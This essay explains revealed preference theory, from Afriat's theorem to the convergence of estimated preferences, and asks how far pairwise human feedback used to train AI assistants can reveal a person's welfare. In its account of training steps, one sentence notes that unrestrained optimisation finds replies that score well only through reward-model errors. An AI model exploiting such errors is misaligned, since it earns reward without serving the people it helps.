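# Whether human feedback can reveal a person's welfare ordering when many utility functions fit the same choices

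## Choices, utility functions and welfare orderings

Developers of AI assistants train their systems partly on human feedback. People compare two replies to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the system to give more replies of the preferred kind. This gives the developers a record of choices, but they would like to know which outcomes are better for the principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts. A welfare ordering ranks outcomes by how good they are for a person, and it may differ from the ranking that the person's choices suggest.

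Welfare economists have long worked on the same problem. They can observe what people buy, but to judge whether a policy or a division of goods leaves people better off, their theory requires each person's utility function, which nobody observes. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2021) examines which conclusions about welfare can still be drawn when an economist has only a record of past choices and many utility functions fit it. The same question arises for the comparisons that train AI systems, where much may depend on replies that nobody compared.

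### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "somebody prefers X to Y". This differs from the claim "X is better than Y", which doesn't refer to any person. Theorists usually require a person's preferences to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two alternatives, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a person who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z.

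A ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared is an incomplete relation. Sometimes a gap exists because the person cannot compare the two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In other cases the person has a definite view, but the observer has not seen a choice that reveals it. Chambers and Echenique work with this second kind of gap, which comes from limited data. Both kinds occur in human feedback, and they can look the same to an observer.

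When preferences are complete and transitive (and, for infinite sets of alternatives, meet a technical continuity condition), a utility function can represent them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on the foundations of economics, explains this with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down the alternatives, putting the ones she prefers on higher lines and the ones she is indifferent between on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function for her. The numbers record only positions on the sheet, not pleasure or usefulness.

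If Jill ranks three replies from an assistant, A above B above C, she could number C, B and A as 1, 2 and 3, or as 1, 2 and 100. Both numberings carry the same ordinal information, meaning they agree on which of any two replies is better. But they can imply different choices when chance is involved. For example, Jill might be offered either B for certain or a gamble with a one in four chance of A and a three in four chance of C. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, she takes the option with the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

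| Utilities of C, B, A | Average utility of the gamble | Utility of B for certain | Jill takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| 1, 2, 100 | 25.75 | 2 | the gamble |
| 10, 20, 30 | 15 | 20 | B |

Multiplying every utility by ten or adding a constant to each doesn't change which gamble has the highest expected utility, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are warm. Stretching only part of the scale can change the choice, because it changes how large one difference in utility is relative to another. Information about these relative sizes is called cardinal, and a ranking alone does not contain it.

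Choices among gambles can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between Jill's utilities. If we set the utility of C at 0 and that of A at 1, the utility of B is the probability of A at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. That probability is one half if her original utilities for C, B and A were 1, 2 and 3, and one in 99 if they were 1, 2 and 100. This procedure works only if her choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory, some of which critics dispute. The usual comparison of two AI replies also involves no gamble.

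Strength of preference still matters in training, because a developer must choose one model to answer many questions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two candidate models. One corrects a dangerous medical error on a single prompt, an improvement worth 100. The other does slightly better on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. A count of wins favours the second model by two to one, even though the first is far better, because the count leaves out the size of each improvement.

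### Which utility functions fit

A utility function rationalises a set of choices if maximising it could have produced them. The idea of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. For purchases, Chambers and Echenique's condition is that any bundle of goods with a higher utility than the one a person bought must have cost more than she spent. A function that gives every bundle the same utility meets this condition for any data, because no bundle has a higher utility than the one she bought. Chambers and Echenique therefore also require utility to increase with the quantities of goods.

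Some non-constant utility functions also give degenerate explanations of choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function explains this by ranking apples above oranges. A function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well. The second function is useless for predicting later purchases, but the observed purchases alone do not rule it out.

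Suppose an observer does not know Jill's ranking of the three replies but has seen her choose A over B. Nobody has shown her C. If there are no ties, three replies allow six rankings. Her choice fits three of them (A–B–C, A–C–B and C–A–B) and rules out the three that put B above A (B–A–C, B–C–A and C–B–A). Reply C might therefore be the worst, the middle or the best. The remaining rankings agree only that A is above B, so that single comparison is the incomplete relation the observer can defend. It is enough to show that B cannot be the best reply. Two of the remaining rankings put A above C and one puts C above A, but this does not establish odds of two to one, because turning a count of rankings into a probability requires a further assumption about how likely each ranking was to begin with.

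Once Jill has picked A over B, how much a second comparison reveals depends on its result. If she picks B over C, the whole ranking is settled, because transitivity implies A over C. If she picks C over A, the ranking must be C–A–B. If she picks A over C, the order of B and C stays open. Repeating the comparison of A and B, however many times, tells the observer nothing about C.

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces statistical imprecision but does not solve an identification problem, however large the sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits this distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) formally defines a model as identified when no two different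 values of its unobserved parameters generate the same distribution of observable data. Jill's ranking of A against B is identified if we assume that she picks what she prefers. Her full ranking is only partially identified, because the data rule out some rankings but leave more than one possible.

Manski writes that researchers long treated identification as all or nothing and added assumptions until they got a single answer. The alternative is to accept a range of answers, as in this example with missing data. Suppose a developer asks users to choose between two replies, A and B, and 80% respond, of whom 60% choose A. Then 48% of all users have chosen A. The 20% who didn't respond might all prefer A or all prefer B, so the true share who prefer A is between 48% and 68%. Asking ten times as many users at the same response rate would not narrow this range. The developer can get a single figure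 of 60% by assuming that users who didn't respond prefer A at the same rate as those who did, but nothing in the responses supports that assumption. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

### Choosing, preferring and being better off

Jill's choice of A is evidence that she prefers A. It may also be evidence, though probably weaker, that A is good for her. These are separate claims, and either could be false.

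People who are wrong about their options can choose something other than what they prefer. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison when he could still have run away with her. His choice does not show that he preferred death to eloping, because he did not know that eloping was still possible. An observer can therefore infer preferences from choices only by assuming something about the chooser's beliefs. For a person rating AI replies, these include beliefs about whether a source cited in a reply exists. Choices also depend on manners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange.

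How far preference differs from welfare depends partly on how one uses the word "preference". In everyday English, Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed home because she had promised to babysit. Economists would say that she preferred to stay home, because they define preference to include everything the person considers relevant, such as a promise. This usage ties preference closely to choice but separates it from welfare, since Bonnie may well have had a worse evening at home. People's choices reflect their concern for others, their views on justice and their ideals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be tied tightly to both choice and welfare. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo responds by separating two senses of the word, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, writing about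 AI, point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour.

Philosophers also disagree about what welfare is. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) sorts the main views by whether they take welfare to consist in mental states such as happiness, in the satisfaction of one's own preferences, or in having certain goods, such as health or friendship, whatever one feels about them. Feedback bears most directly on welfare under the preference-satisfaction view. But most defenders of that view count only the preferences a person would have with full information and clear thinking, which are hard to determine.

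Suppose someone asks an assistant about a mole that has changed shape. One reply reassures her, and the other urges her to see a doctor this week. She marks the reassuring reply as better. She might have done so for either of two reasons, and the developer would receive the same label for both. Perhaps she thought the reassuring reply was accurate and would switch if she learned otherwise, in which case her choice doesn't match her preference. Or perhaps she suspected that the second reply was right and still wanted to hear the first. Her choice then matches her preference, but the reply she prefers is worse for her on any view of welfare that counts her health.

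### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning is training by reward: a system tries things, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Somebody has to define the reward, and engineers find it hard to write a rule for a goal such as giving helpful answers without leaving loopholes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it, learns the objective from people's reactions instead. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual steps:

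1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good replies that people wrote.
2. They show people pairs of replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one pair from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected reply is "Jacob Zuma"; the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a current source.
3. They train a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer by giving each reply a score. This takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices, usually the Bradley-Terry model, on which a larger difference in score makes the preference more probable.
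4. They adjust the assistant's policy, the rule that says how it responds in each situation (possibly at random), so that its replies score highly on average. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first step, because unrestrained optimisation tends to find replies that score well only through errors in the reward model.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that these methods still assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current methods for treating preferences as static and the same for everyone.

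In economic terms, a reward model is a utility function that a developer has fitted to choices. It returns a score for any reply, including replies like C that nobody compared with anything. The score depends partly on the comparisons and partly on how the network generalises and on its designers' assumptions.

How much such a score can reveal about anyone's welfare depends on the data, on the assumptions about how choices arise, and on how the developer uses the ranking. In Jill's case, it matters whether anyone ever showed her C next to A or B. The assumptions can matter even more. If she always picks what she prefers, three rankings remain. If she sometimes clicks the wrong button, all six remain possible, though one click still makes some more likely than others. If she reliably picked the worse reply, the remaining rankings would be the three that the first assumption rules out. Zhi-Xuan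 and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observed behaviour cannot exclude even this last hypothesis, with or without a bias towards simpler explanations. As for use, an assistant that will only ever choose between A and B can ignore C, but one that must find the best of the three has to know how C compares. An assistant that must decide whether a small chance of A is worth the risk of C needs more than Jill's complete ranking, because it has to know whether her numbers are closer to 1, 2 and 3 or to 1, 2 and 100.

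## What one person's purchases reveal about their preferences

Samuelson proposed comparing what a shopper bought with what she could have bought for the same money. Suppose Jill shops for rice and beans, and the bundle (1, 2) is one kilo of rice and two kilos of beans. An observer records four shopping trips, and Jill spends four dollars on each.

| Trip | Price of rice | Price of beans | Jill buys |
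|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | (0, 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | (2, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | (4, 0) |

The numbers come from an example by Chambers and Echenique. They are small enough to work through by hand, and they determine some comparisons but not others.

### Reading a ranking off the budget

On trip 1 Jill bought (1, 2). At those prices (0, 4) also cost four dollars, so she could have bought that instead. If she buys what she prefers, she ranks (1, 2) at least as high as (0, 4). Economists call this a direct revealed preference, and it holds between the bundle she bought and any bundle that cost no more at the time. On trip 2 she had the same money and faced the same prices, but bought (0, 4). She therefore also ranks (0, 4) at least as high as (1, 2), so she must be indifferent between the two. Trips 3 and 4 likewise show that she is indifferent between (2, 1) and (4, 0).

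If more of both goods is always better, the observer can conclude that the bundle Jill bought is strictly better than any bundle that cost less. On trip 1, for example, (1, 1) would have cost three dollars, and Jill spent four. The fourth dollar could have bought a little more of both goods, making a bundle better than (1, 1). Jill chose (1, 2) instead, so (1, 2) is at least as good as that larger bundle and therefore strictly better than (1, 1).

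Linking comparisons can reveal further preferences. Suppose Jill makes a fifth trip when both goods cost one dollar, and spends three dollars on (2, 1) when she could have bought (1, 2) for the same money. She has now bought (4, 0) when she could afford (2, 1), (2, 1) when she could afford (1, 2), and (1, 2) when she could afford (0, 4). By transitivity, (4, 0) is at least as good as (0, 4), although she never bought either when she could afford the other. This is an indirect revealed preference. Without the fifth trip, no chain joins (4, 0) and (0, 4). At the prices of trips 1 and 2, (2, 1) costs five dollars and (4, 0) costs eight, so she could afford neither. At the prices of trips 3 and 4, she could not afford (1, 2) or (0, 4), which cost five and eight dollars.

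A chain may also loop back to its start. If every link means "at least as good", Jill is indifferent among the bundles in the loop. If any link is strict, the loop is a contradiction, because it makes some bundle strictly better than itself. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictory loops. A shopper would violate it by buying two kilos of rice when rice costs two dollars a kilo and beans cost one, and then two kilos of beans when the prices are reversed. Each time she could have bought the other bundle for half the money, so each bundle would have to be strictly better than the other. Jill's four trips satisfy GARP, since their only loops are ties. Real shoppers do sometimes violate it, though Chambers and Echenique cite evidence that the violations are fairly small in many settings.

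### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because utility cannot fall or stay level around a loop and also rise. The converse is much less obvious, but in 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that whenever a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some well-behaved utility function rationalises all of them. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a proof whose intermediate step is to find two numbers for each trip.

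The first number, $u_t$, is the utility of the bundle $x_t$ that the shopper bought on trip $t$. The second, $\lambda_t$, must be positive and can be read as the value of an extra dollar on that trip. Write $p_t \cdot x$ for the cost of a bundle $x$ at the prices of trip $t$. Afriat's inequalities require, for every pair of trips $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\,(p_t \cdot x_s - p_t \cdot x_t).$$

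Under these inequalities, bundle $s$ can be better than bundle $t$ by at most the value of the extra money $s$ would have cost on trip $t$. If $s$ would have cost no more, it can't be better, so the numbers are consistent with every revealed preference. Dziewulski and colleagues construct suitable numbers one at a time whenever GARP holds. A computer can also search for them directly, because the inequalities are linear.

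If we set every $\lambda_t$ to 1 for Jill, trips 1 and 2 imply $u_1 = u_2$, and trips 3 and 4 imply $u_3 = u_4$. At trip 1's prices, (2, 1) would have cost one dollar more than Jill spent, so $u_3$ can exceed $u_1$ by at most 1. By the same reasoning, $u_1$ can exceed $u_3$ by at most 1. Any gap within those limits fits her purchases, whichever pair has the higher utility.

Once the numbers are in hand, they give a utility function for every bundle, including those Jill never bought:

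$$U(x) = \min_t \,\big[u_t + \lambda_t\,(p_t \cdot x - p_t \cdot x_t)\big].$$

Each trip puts a ceiling on how good $x$ can be, and the function takes the lowest ceiling. With $r$ kilos of rice and $b$ kilos of beans, setting $u_1 = u_2 = 1$ and $u_3 = u_4 = 0$ gives

$$u_{\text{beans}}(r, b) = \min(2r + b - 3,\; r + 2b - 4).$$

Swapping the ones and zeros gives

$$u_{\text{rice}}(r, b) = \min(2r + b - 4,\; r + 2b - 3).$$

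Someone maximising either function could have made all four of Jill's purchases. But $u_{\text{beans}}$ gives (0, 4) a utility of 1 and (4, 0) a utility of 0, while $u_{\text{rice}}$ does the opposite. So we can't tell from her purchases whether she would rather have four kilos of beans or four kilos of rice.

Afriat's theorem needs an assumption that Jill wants more of something. Without one, a constant utility function would fit any purchases, even those that violate GARP. It is enough to assume that near every bundle there is another she strictly prefers, so she is never completely satisfied. Under this weak assumption, if any preference fits her purchases, so does a continuous and strictly increasing utility function.

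Afriat's function is also concave, without any further assumption, because it is the minimum of several straight-line functions. A function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. A mixture is then at least as good as the worse of the two bundles, and a preference with this property is called convex. There is also an economic reason why purchases cannot contradict concavity. Suppose a shopper dislikes mixtures, so that some of her indifference curves (the lines joining bundles she finds equally good) have dents in them. When each good has a fixed price per kilo, the edge of her budget is a straight line. She never chooses a bundle inside a dent, because she can find a better one along that line, on one side or the other. Her purchases therefore look just like those of someone whose indifference curves had the dents filled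 in.

### When one bundle is better under every function that fits

Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one utility function fits the purchases, but in general a great many do. Chambers and Echenique use a relation they call besting to identify the comparisons that are the same under every increasing, concave utility function that fits.

A bundle x bests a bundle y if x is a weighted average of bundles that are each revealed, directly or through a chain of comparisons, to be at least as good as y. It strictly bests y if at least one bundle with positive weight in that average is revealed to be strictly better than y. If a bundle Jill bought is revealed to be at least as good as y, or strictly better, then any bundle with at least as much of every good counts as revealed to be so too. A bundle with more of every good than the one she bought counts as strictly better than y in either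 case.

Their Theorem 1 states that, if some increasing utility function rationalises the purchases, x strictly bests y if and only if every increasing, concave function that rationalises them gives x a higher utility than y.

Take x = (1, 3) and y = (0, 4). Jill never bought (1, 3). The bundle (1.5, 2.5) contains more of both goods than (1, 2), which she revealed to be at least as good as (0, 4), so (1.5, 2.5) is strictly better than (0, 4). And (1, 3) is a mixture of the two, with a weight of two thirds on (1.5, 2.5) and one third on (0, 4). It therefore strictly bests (0, 4). For any concave utility function u that fits,

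$$u(1, 3) \;\ge\; \tfrac{2}{3}\,u(1.5, 2.5) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,u(0, 4) \;>\; u(0, 4).$$

The first step uses concavity and the second uses the revealed preference, which completes the easy half of the theorem. The harder half is the converse, that if x does not strictly best y, then some increasing, concave function fits every purchase and ranks y at least as high as x. Neither of Jill's bundles (0, 4) and (4, 0) strictly bests the other, as $u_{\text{beans}}$ and $u_{\text{rice}}$ show.

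Before this theorem, *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to test purchases for consistency with utility maximisation and recover preferences from them without assuming a particular formula for utility. Its method for comparing two bundles that nobody has bought, as Chambers and Echenique restate it, uses hypothetical prices. To find out whether (1, 3) must be better than (0, 4) for Jill, the observer checks whether there are prices at which she could have bought (1, 3) without the purchase implying that she strictly prefers it to (0, 4). If such prices exist, (0, 4) might still be at least as good; otherwise, (1, 3) must be better.

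Call the imaginary prices $q_r$ and $q_b$. Neither may be negative, and at least one must be positive. At these prices (1, 3) must not cost more than (1, 2), because buying the dearer bundle would reveal it to be strictly better than (1, 2), and so better than (0, 4). It must not cost more than (0, 4) either. The two conditions are

$$q_r + 3q_b \le q_r + 2q_b \quad\text{and}\quad q_r + 3q_b \le 4q_b.$$

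The first reduces to $q_b \le 0$ and the second to $q_r \le q_b$, so both prices would have to be zero. No admissible prices exist, and (1, 3) is better than (0, 4) under every increasing, concave function that fits.

The same test gives a different result for (0, 4) and (4, 0). With rice at two dollars and beans at one, (0, 4) costs four dollars, the same as (1, 2), while (2, 1) costs five and (4, 0) costs eight. Jill could have bought (0, 4) at these prices without revealing that she strictly prefers it to (4, 0), which is what happened on trip 2. The same reasoning applies to (4, 0) with rice at one dollar and beans at two.

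Chambers and Echenique derive their theorem from Varian's inequalities. When a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are always weights that combine them into a contradiction. For (1, 3) and (0, 4), two thirds of $q_b \le 0$ plus one third of $q_r - q_b \le 0$ gives $(q_r + q_b)/3 \le 0$, which is impossible for prices that aren't both zero. These are the weights of the mixture that made (1, 3) strictly best (0, 4). Varian's version gives a yes or no for each pair of bundles. The besting relation also shows why, by listing which of Jill's purchases to mix and in what proportions.

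### How much convexity contributes

Theorem 1 considers only concave utility functions. Since concavity costs nothing in fitting the purchases, this can look like a harmless technicality. It is not harmless for the conclusions, though, because functions that fit equally well can disagree about bundles that Jill never bought. Consider

$$u_{\text{bumpy}}(r, b) = \max\{\min(r{+}1, b{-}3),\ \min(r, b{-}1),\ \min(b{+}1, r{-}3),\ \min(b, r{-}1)\}.$$

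This function rises whenever both quantities rise, and each of Jill's four purchases maximises it at the prices she faced, but its indifference curves are not convex everywhere. The table compares it with the two concave functions.

| Function | (1, 2) | (0, 4) | (2, 1) | (4, 0) | (1, 3) | (0.6, 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_{\text{beans}}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| $u_{\text{rice}}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
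| $u_{\text{bumpy}}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the bundle (0.6, 3.1) has a little more of both goods than (0.5, 3), the midpoint of (1, 2) and (0, 4), so every concave function that fits ranks it above (0, 4). But $u_{\text{bumpy}}$ ranks it below. Jill's purchases can't settle which ranking is right, because dents do not show up in purchases at fixed prices. An observer who reports that (0.6, 3.1) is better for her is assuming that she likes mixtures. That assumption is usually reasonable for food, but less so for someone choosing between a week in the mountains and a week at sea who has no wish to spend half a week at each.

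Convexity is needed only to rank the bundle (1, 3) strictly above (0, 4). The bundle (1, 3) contains everything in (1, 2) plus another kilo of beans, so any increasing function ranks it at least as high as (0, 4), and $u_{\text{bumpy}}$ ranks the two equally. Chambers and Echenique don't require utility to rise unless the quantity of every good rises. If more of a single good always raised utility, the extra kilo of beans would make the ranking strict without convexity.

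Other kinds of choice can test convexity. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) determine when a set of weak and strict comparisons, from any source, is compatible with a convex preference. They show that requiring convexity adds no restriction for nonlinear budgets in which any mixture of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable, as happens with bulk discounts. For nonlinear budgets in general, some choices are compatible with a preference but not with a convex one.

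When a shop rations goods, a person's choices can form no loop and still fit no increasing, convex preference. Suppose rice costs five dollars a kilo and beans three, Jill has twenty dollars, and the shop sells nobody more than 2.5 kilos of beans. She buys 4 kilos of rice and no beans, written (4, 0), when she could have had (2.5, 2.5) for the same money. On another day the prices are swapped and the shop limits rice to 2.5 kilos instead. She buys (0, 4), again passing over (2.5, 2.5). Her choices form no loop because the limits kept each of the bundles she bought out of reach on the day she bought the other. But if her preference were convex, (2, 2), the midpoint of those two bundles, would be at least as good as the worse of them. If it were also increasing, (2.5, 2.5) would be better than (2, 2) and therefore better than that worse bundle, yet she chose both bundles over (2.5, 2.5).

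Quah and Tang's general test follows this pattern. It checks which options in a finite menu could be the worst. Under convexity, every mixture of the options is at least as good as the worst one, and so is anything known to be at least as good as such a mixture. Adding these to the set and repeating the process can give more options that are at least as good as the worst. An option cannot be the worst if it is known to be strictly better than something in this set. If this rules out every option in some menu, no convex preference fits the choices. In the rationing example, the test rules out both (4, 0) and (0, 4), since each is known to be strictly better than their mixture (2, 2).

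The same test can show which rankings follow from convexity and the known comparisons. To find out whether x must be at least as good as y, Quah and Tang add the opposite claim, that y is strictly better than x, and check whether some menu now fails. If one does, every convex preference that fits the comparisons ranks x at least as high as y. They use a similar check for strict rankings. The method does roughly what Varian's program does for purchases, but it works on any collection of comparisons and doesn't use prices. It therefore applies to choices between gambles, where a mixture of two gambles means running one or the other with given probabilities.

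Quah and Tang also tried the test on experimental data from 103 people who each made 37 choices between pairs of lotteries. One version required only that a person prefer a lottery with a better chance of reaching every level of winnings. Such a preference fitted all the choices of 100 people, and a convex one fitted the same 100. The other version also required risk aversion. Then a preference fitted all the choices of only 20 people, and a convex one fitted 19. With one choice per person set aside, the numbers rose to 46 and 34. So how safe it is to assume convexity depends on what else the observer assumes. Convexity ruled out nobody under the weaker requirement, but it ruled out about a quarter of those who met the stronger one with one choice set aside.

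### Whether more choices close the gaps

The ranking inferred from Jill's purchases has gaps because the observer has seen only four. Chambers and Echenique acknowledge that their results would not be interesting if choice data fixed people's preferences precisely. But they argue that recovering a preference is not straightforward even from large data sets, and that the known results on recovery require data covering a rich enough range of budgets.

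An additional purchase may or may not help rank (4, 0) and (0, 4). The imagined fifth trip, on which Jill spent three dollars on (2, 1) when both goods cost a dollar, linked the two bundles. Suppose she had instead spent four dollars on (2, 2) at the same prices, when she could have bought either (4, 0) or (0, 4). The observer would learn that (2, 2) is at least as good as either of them, but some solutions to Afriat's inequalities would still rank (0, 4) higher and others (4, 0). People who like variety buy mixed bundles, so an observer seldom sees them choose directly between bundles that contain only one good.

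Even knowing what a person would buy at every combination of prices and income can fail to identify her preferences. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, gave an example of two different preferences that lead to the same purchases in every case. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) traces the example to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Both preferences are increasing and strictly convex, so neither is odd in the way $u_{\text{bumpy}}$ is. Purchases reveal the rate at which a person would trade one good for another at the bundle she buys, and the two preferences share those rates but rank some pairs of bundles in opposite orders. Asking her to choose directly between two such bundles would distinguish the two preferences.

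Mas-Colell also found that a Lipschitz condition, which limits how abruptly preferences can change between nearby bundles, excludes such cases. If preferences satisfy this condition and are also increasing and convex, full knowledge of a person's purchases determines the preference. In 1978 he turned to the more realistic case of a growing but finite list of purchases. According to *Afriat's Theorem for General Budgets*, he found conditions under which adding observations in a regular way can fully identify the consumer's preference.

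Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) ask in *Exact inference from finite market data* what an observer can know for certain after finitely many purchases, rather than approximately in the long run. They assume that preferences are smooth, which roughly means that a twice-differentiable utility function with suitably curved indifference curves can represent them. They also assume that prices vary enough for the purchases eventually to come close to every bundle in the region of interest. Under these assumptions, if a person strictly prefers x to y, some finite number of purchases will contain a chain that proves it.

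Enough purchases will reveal a person's preference between any two bundles, unless the person is indifferent, but Kübler and colleagues point out that no number of purchases fixed in advance is enough for every pair. Similarly, a ruler with fine enough marks can separate any two different lengths, but on any given ruler some different lengths fall between the same two marks. An observer who has found no chain between two bundles therefore can't tell whether the person is indifferent between them or whether more purchases would produce a chain.

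Predicting purchases is easier than ranking every pair of bundles. Kübler and colleagues show that for any bounded range of prices (kept away from zero) and any margin of error, an observer with enough data can predict what the person will buy, within that margin, at all prices in the range at once. Pairs that remain unranked have little effect on these predictions, because the person is close to indifferent between the two bundles or would buy neither at those prices. The researchers aim to establish when identification is possible in principle, and they say that their results do not apply directly to empirical work, which also has to deal with measurement error and changing tastes.

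### Choices between two options

People who compare AI replies choose between two options at a time, rather than shopping on a budget. Chambers and colleagues study this kind of data. In their model, an experimenter presents a person with a growing list of pairs, whose options eventually come close to every possible option. After each round, the experimenter picks a preference that fits all the answers so far. Chambers and colleagues ask whether these estimates approach the person's real preference.

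In general, estimates that fit a person's choices need not approach their true preference as the number of choices grows. Suppose the options are amounts of money from zero to one dollar, the person always takes the larger amount, and the experimenter asks only about amounts strictly between the two ends. However many questions she has asked, some continuous preference fits every answer and still ranks zero above a whole dollar. That preference needs to depart from "more is better" only in the small stretches below the lowest amount she has asked about and above the highest. Chambers and colleagues go further and prove that, whatever continuous preference the person has, the experimenter could choose estimates that fit every answer yet come ever closer to complete indifference among all options. This can happen because the estimates can swing up and down in the gaps between the options she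 has asked about.

If the experimenter could see the answers for the whole infinite list, continuity alone would determine the preference. After finitely many answers, continuity rules out very little, because a continuous preference can still change sharply within a small gap. An analysis that assumes unlimited data from the outset therefore misses this difficulty.

Monotonicity again prevents the estimates from behaving strangely in the gaps between questions. Suppose that x is strictly better than y, and that both the person's preference and the experimenter's estimates respect an order that everyone accepts, such as more of every good being better. The experimenter will eventually ask about a pair in which one option is slightly smaller than x and the other slightly larger than y. If the two are close enough to x and y, the person picks the smaller version of x. Any monotone estimate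 that fits this answer must rank x above y, because x beats its smaller version, which beats the larger version of y, which beats y. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every sequence of estimates that fits the answers converges to the true preference. They also show that the whole set of monotone preferences that fit the answers shrinks towards a single point, unless at some stage none fits.

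This result depends heavily on agreement about what counts as an improvement. People agree that more money or more food is better. Chambers and colleagues mention the allocation of school places as a case without such agreement, since monotonicity there would require every family to rank the schools alike. Written replies mostly lack it too, since a longer or more detailed reply is not always better.

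It also matters that the questions cover the full range of options. If the experimenter leaves out a region, the person's preferences within it stay hard to gauge, however many questions she asks about other options. Stronger assumptions can reduce the range she needs to cover. For gambles, expected utility theory implies that one indifference curve determines all the others, so she only needs to ask about enough options to trace one curve.

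Economists disagree about what the estimates represent. Some think a person has a preference in her head and consults it when she chooses, so a good experiment gradually uncovers it. Others hold that preferences are nothing more than choices, which makes it strange to speak of a preference between two options the person will never face. Chambers and colleagues have some sympathy with the second view. They suggest that their conditions give such a preference meaning, because continuity and monotonicity extend a person's actual choices to pairs she has not faced.

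### From a preference to a utility function

Many utility functions represent the same preference, as both sets of numbers did for Jill's ranking of the three replies, so recovering her preference does not identify a unique utility function. If an analyst picks a new representation after each round of data, each one may be stretched differently, and the utility numbers may never converge even when the estimated preferences do. Chambers and colleagues show that, for any utility function representing the true preference, the analyst can choose representations that converge to it, but arbitrarily chosen ones are not guaranteed to converge.

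*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows with a short example that data on gambles do not remove the problem by themselves. Under expected utility theory, the utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, and many theorists take this to mean that choices reveal it. Suppose Jill's utilities for replies C, B and A are 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst already knows her preferences over gambles perfectly. In round $k$, the analyst divides the three numbers by $k$ and then adds a constant, chosen so that their squares sum to one. In round 1,000, the utilities are about 0.5764, 0.5774 and 0.5784. The utilities in every round imply the right choice between any two gambles, but as the rounds go on, all three approach about 0.577. The limit therefore gives every reply the same utility, which represents someone who doesn't care which one she gets.

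Fixing the scale at two points solves this problem. Chambers and colleagues consider gambles over sums of money, and give the smallest sum a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. If the preferences favor more money over less, their convergence then implies convergence of the utilities, for expected utility and for several alternative theories. Requiring the squares to sum to one failed because it did not keep the utilities of the best and worst outcomes apart.

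For bundles of goods, the analyst can also fix the utility numbers by matching each bundle to one that Jill finds just as good and that contains the same amount of each good. If she is indifferent between (0, 4) and (1.2, 1.2), then (0, 4) gets the number 1.2. For preferences that meet some further regularity conditions, Chambers and colleagues show that estimates on this scale converge to the true function even when people sometimes choose against their preferences, provided that they are always more likely, by some fixed margin, to choose the option they prefer.

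In one version of the result, the guaranteed margin of error shrinks in proportion to the number of choices raised to the power −1/(2d), where d is the number of goods. Halving that margin takes sixteen times as many choices with two goods, and about a million times as many with ten. This guarantee covers the worst case, and an analyst who assumes a specific formula for utility may need far less data. Even on this scale, the utility numbers only rank the options.

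## Testing whether an allocation is efficient for a group

An allocation is a list of who gets which goods. It is Pareto efficient when no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Chambers and Echenique show how a planner can test for efficiency using only people's past purchases. The planner doesn't have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, as a developer does when pooling ratings of AI outputs from people who disagree.

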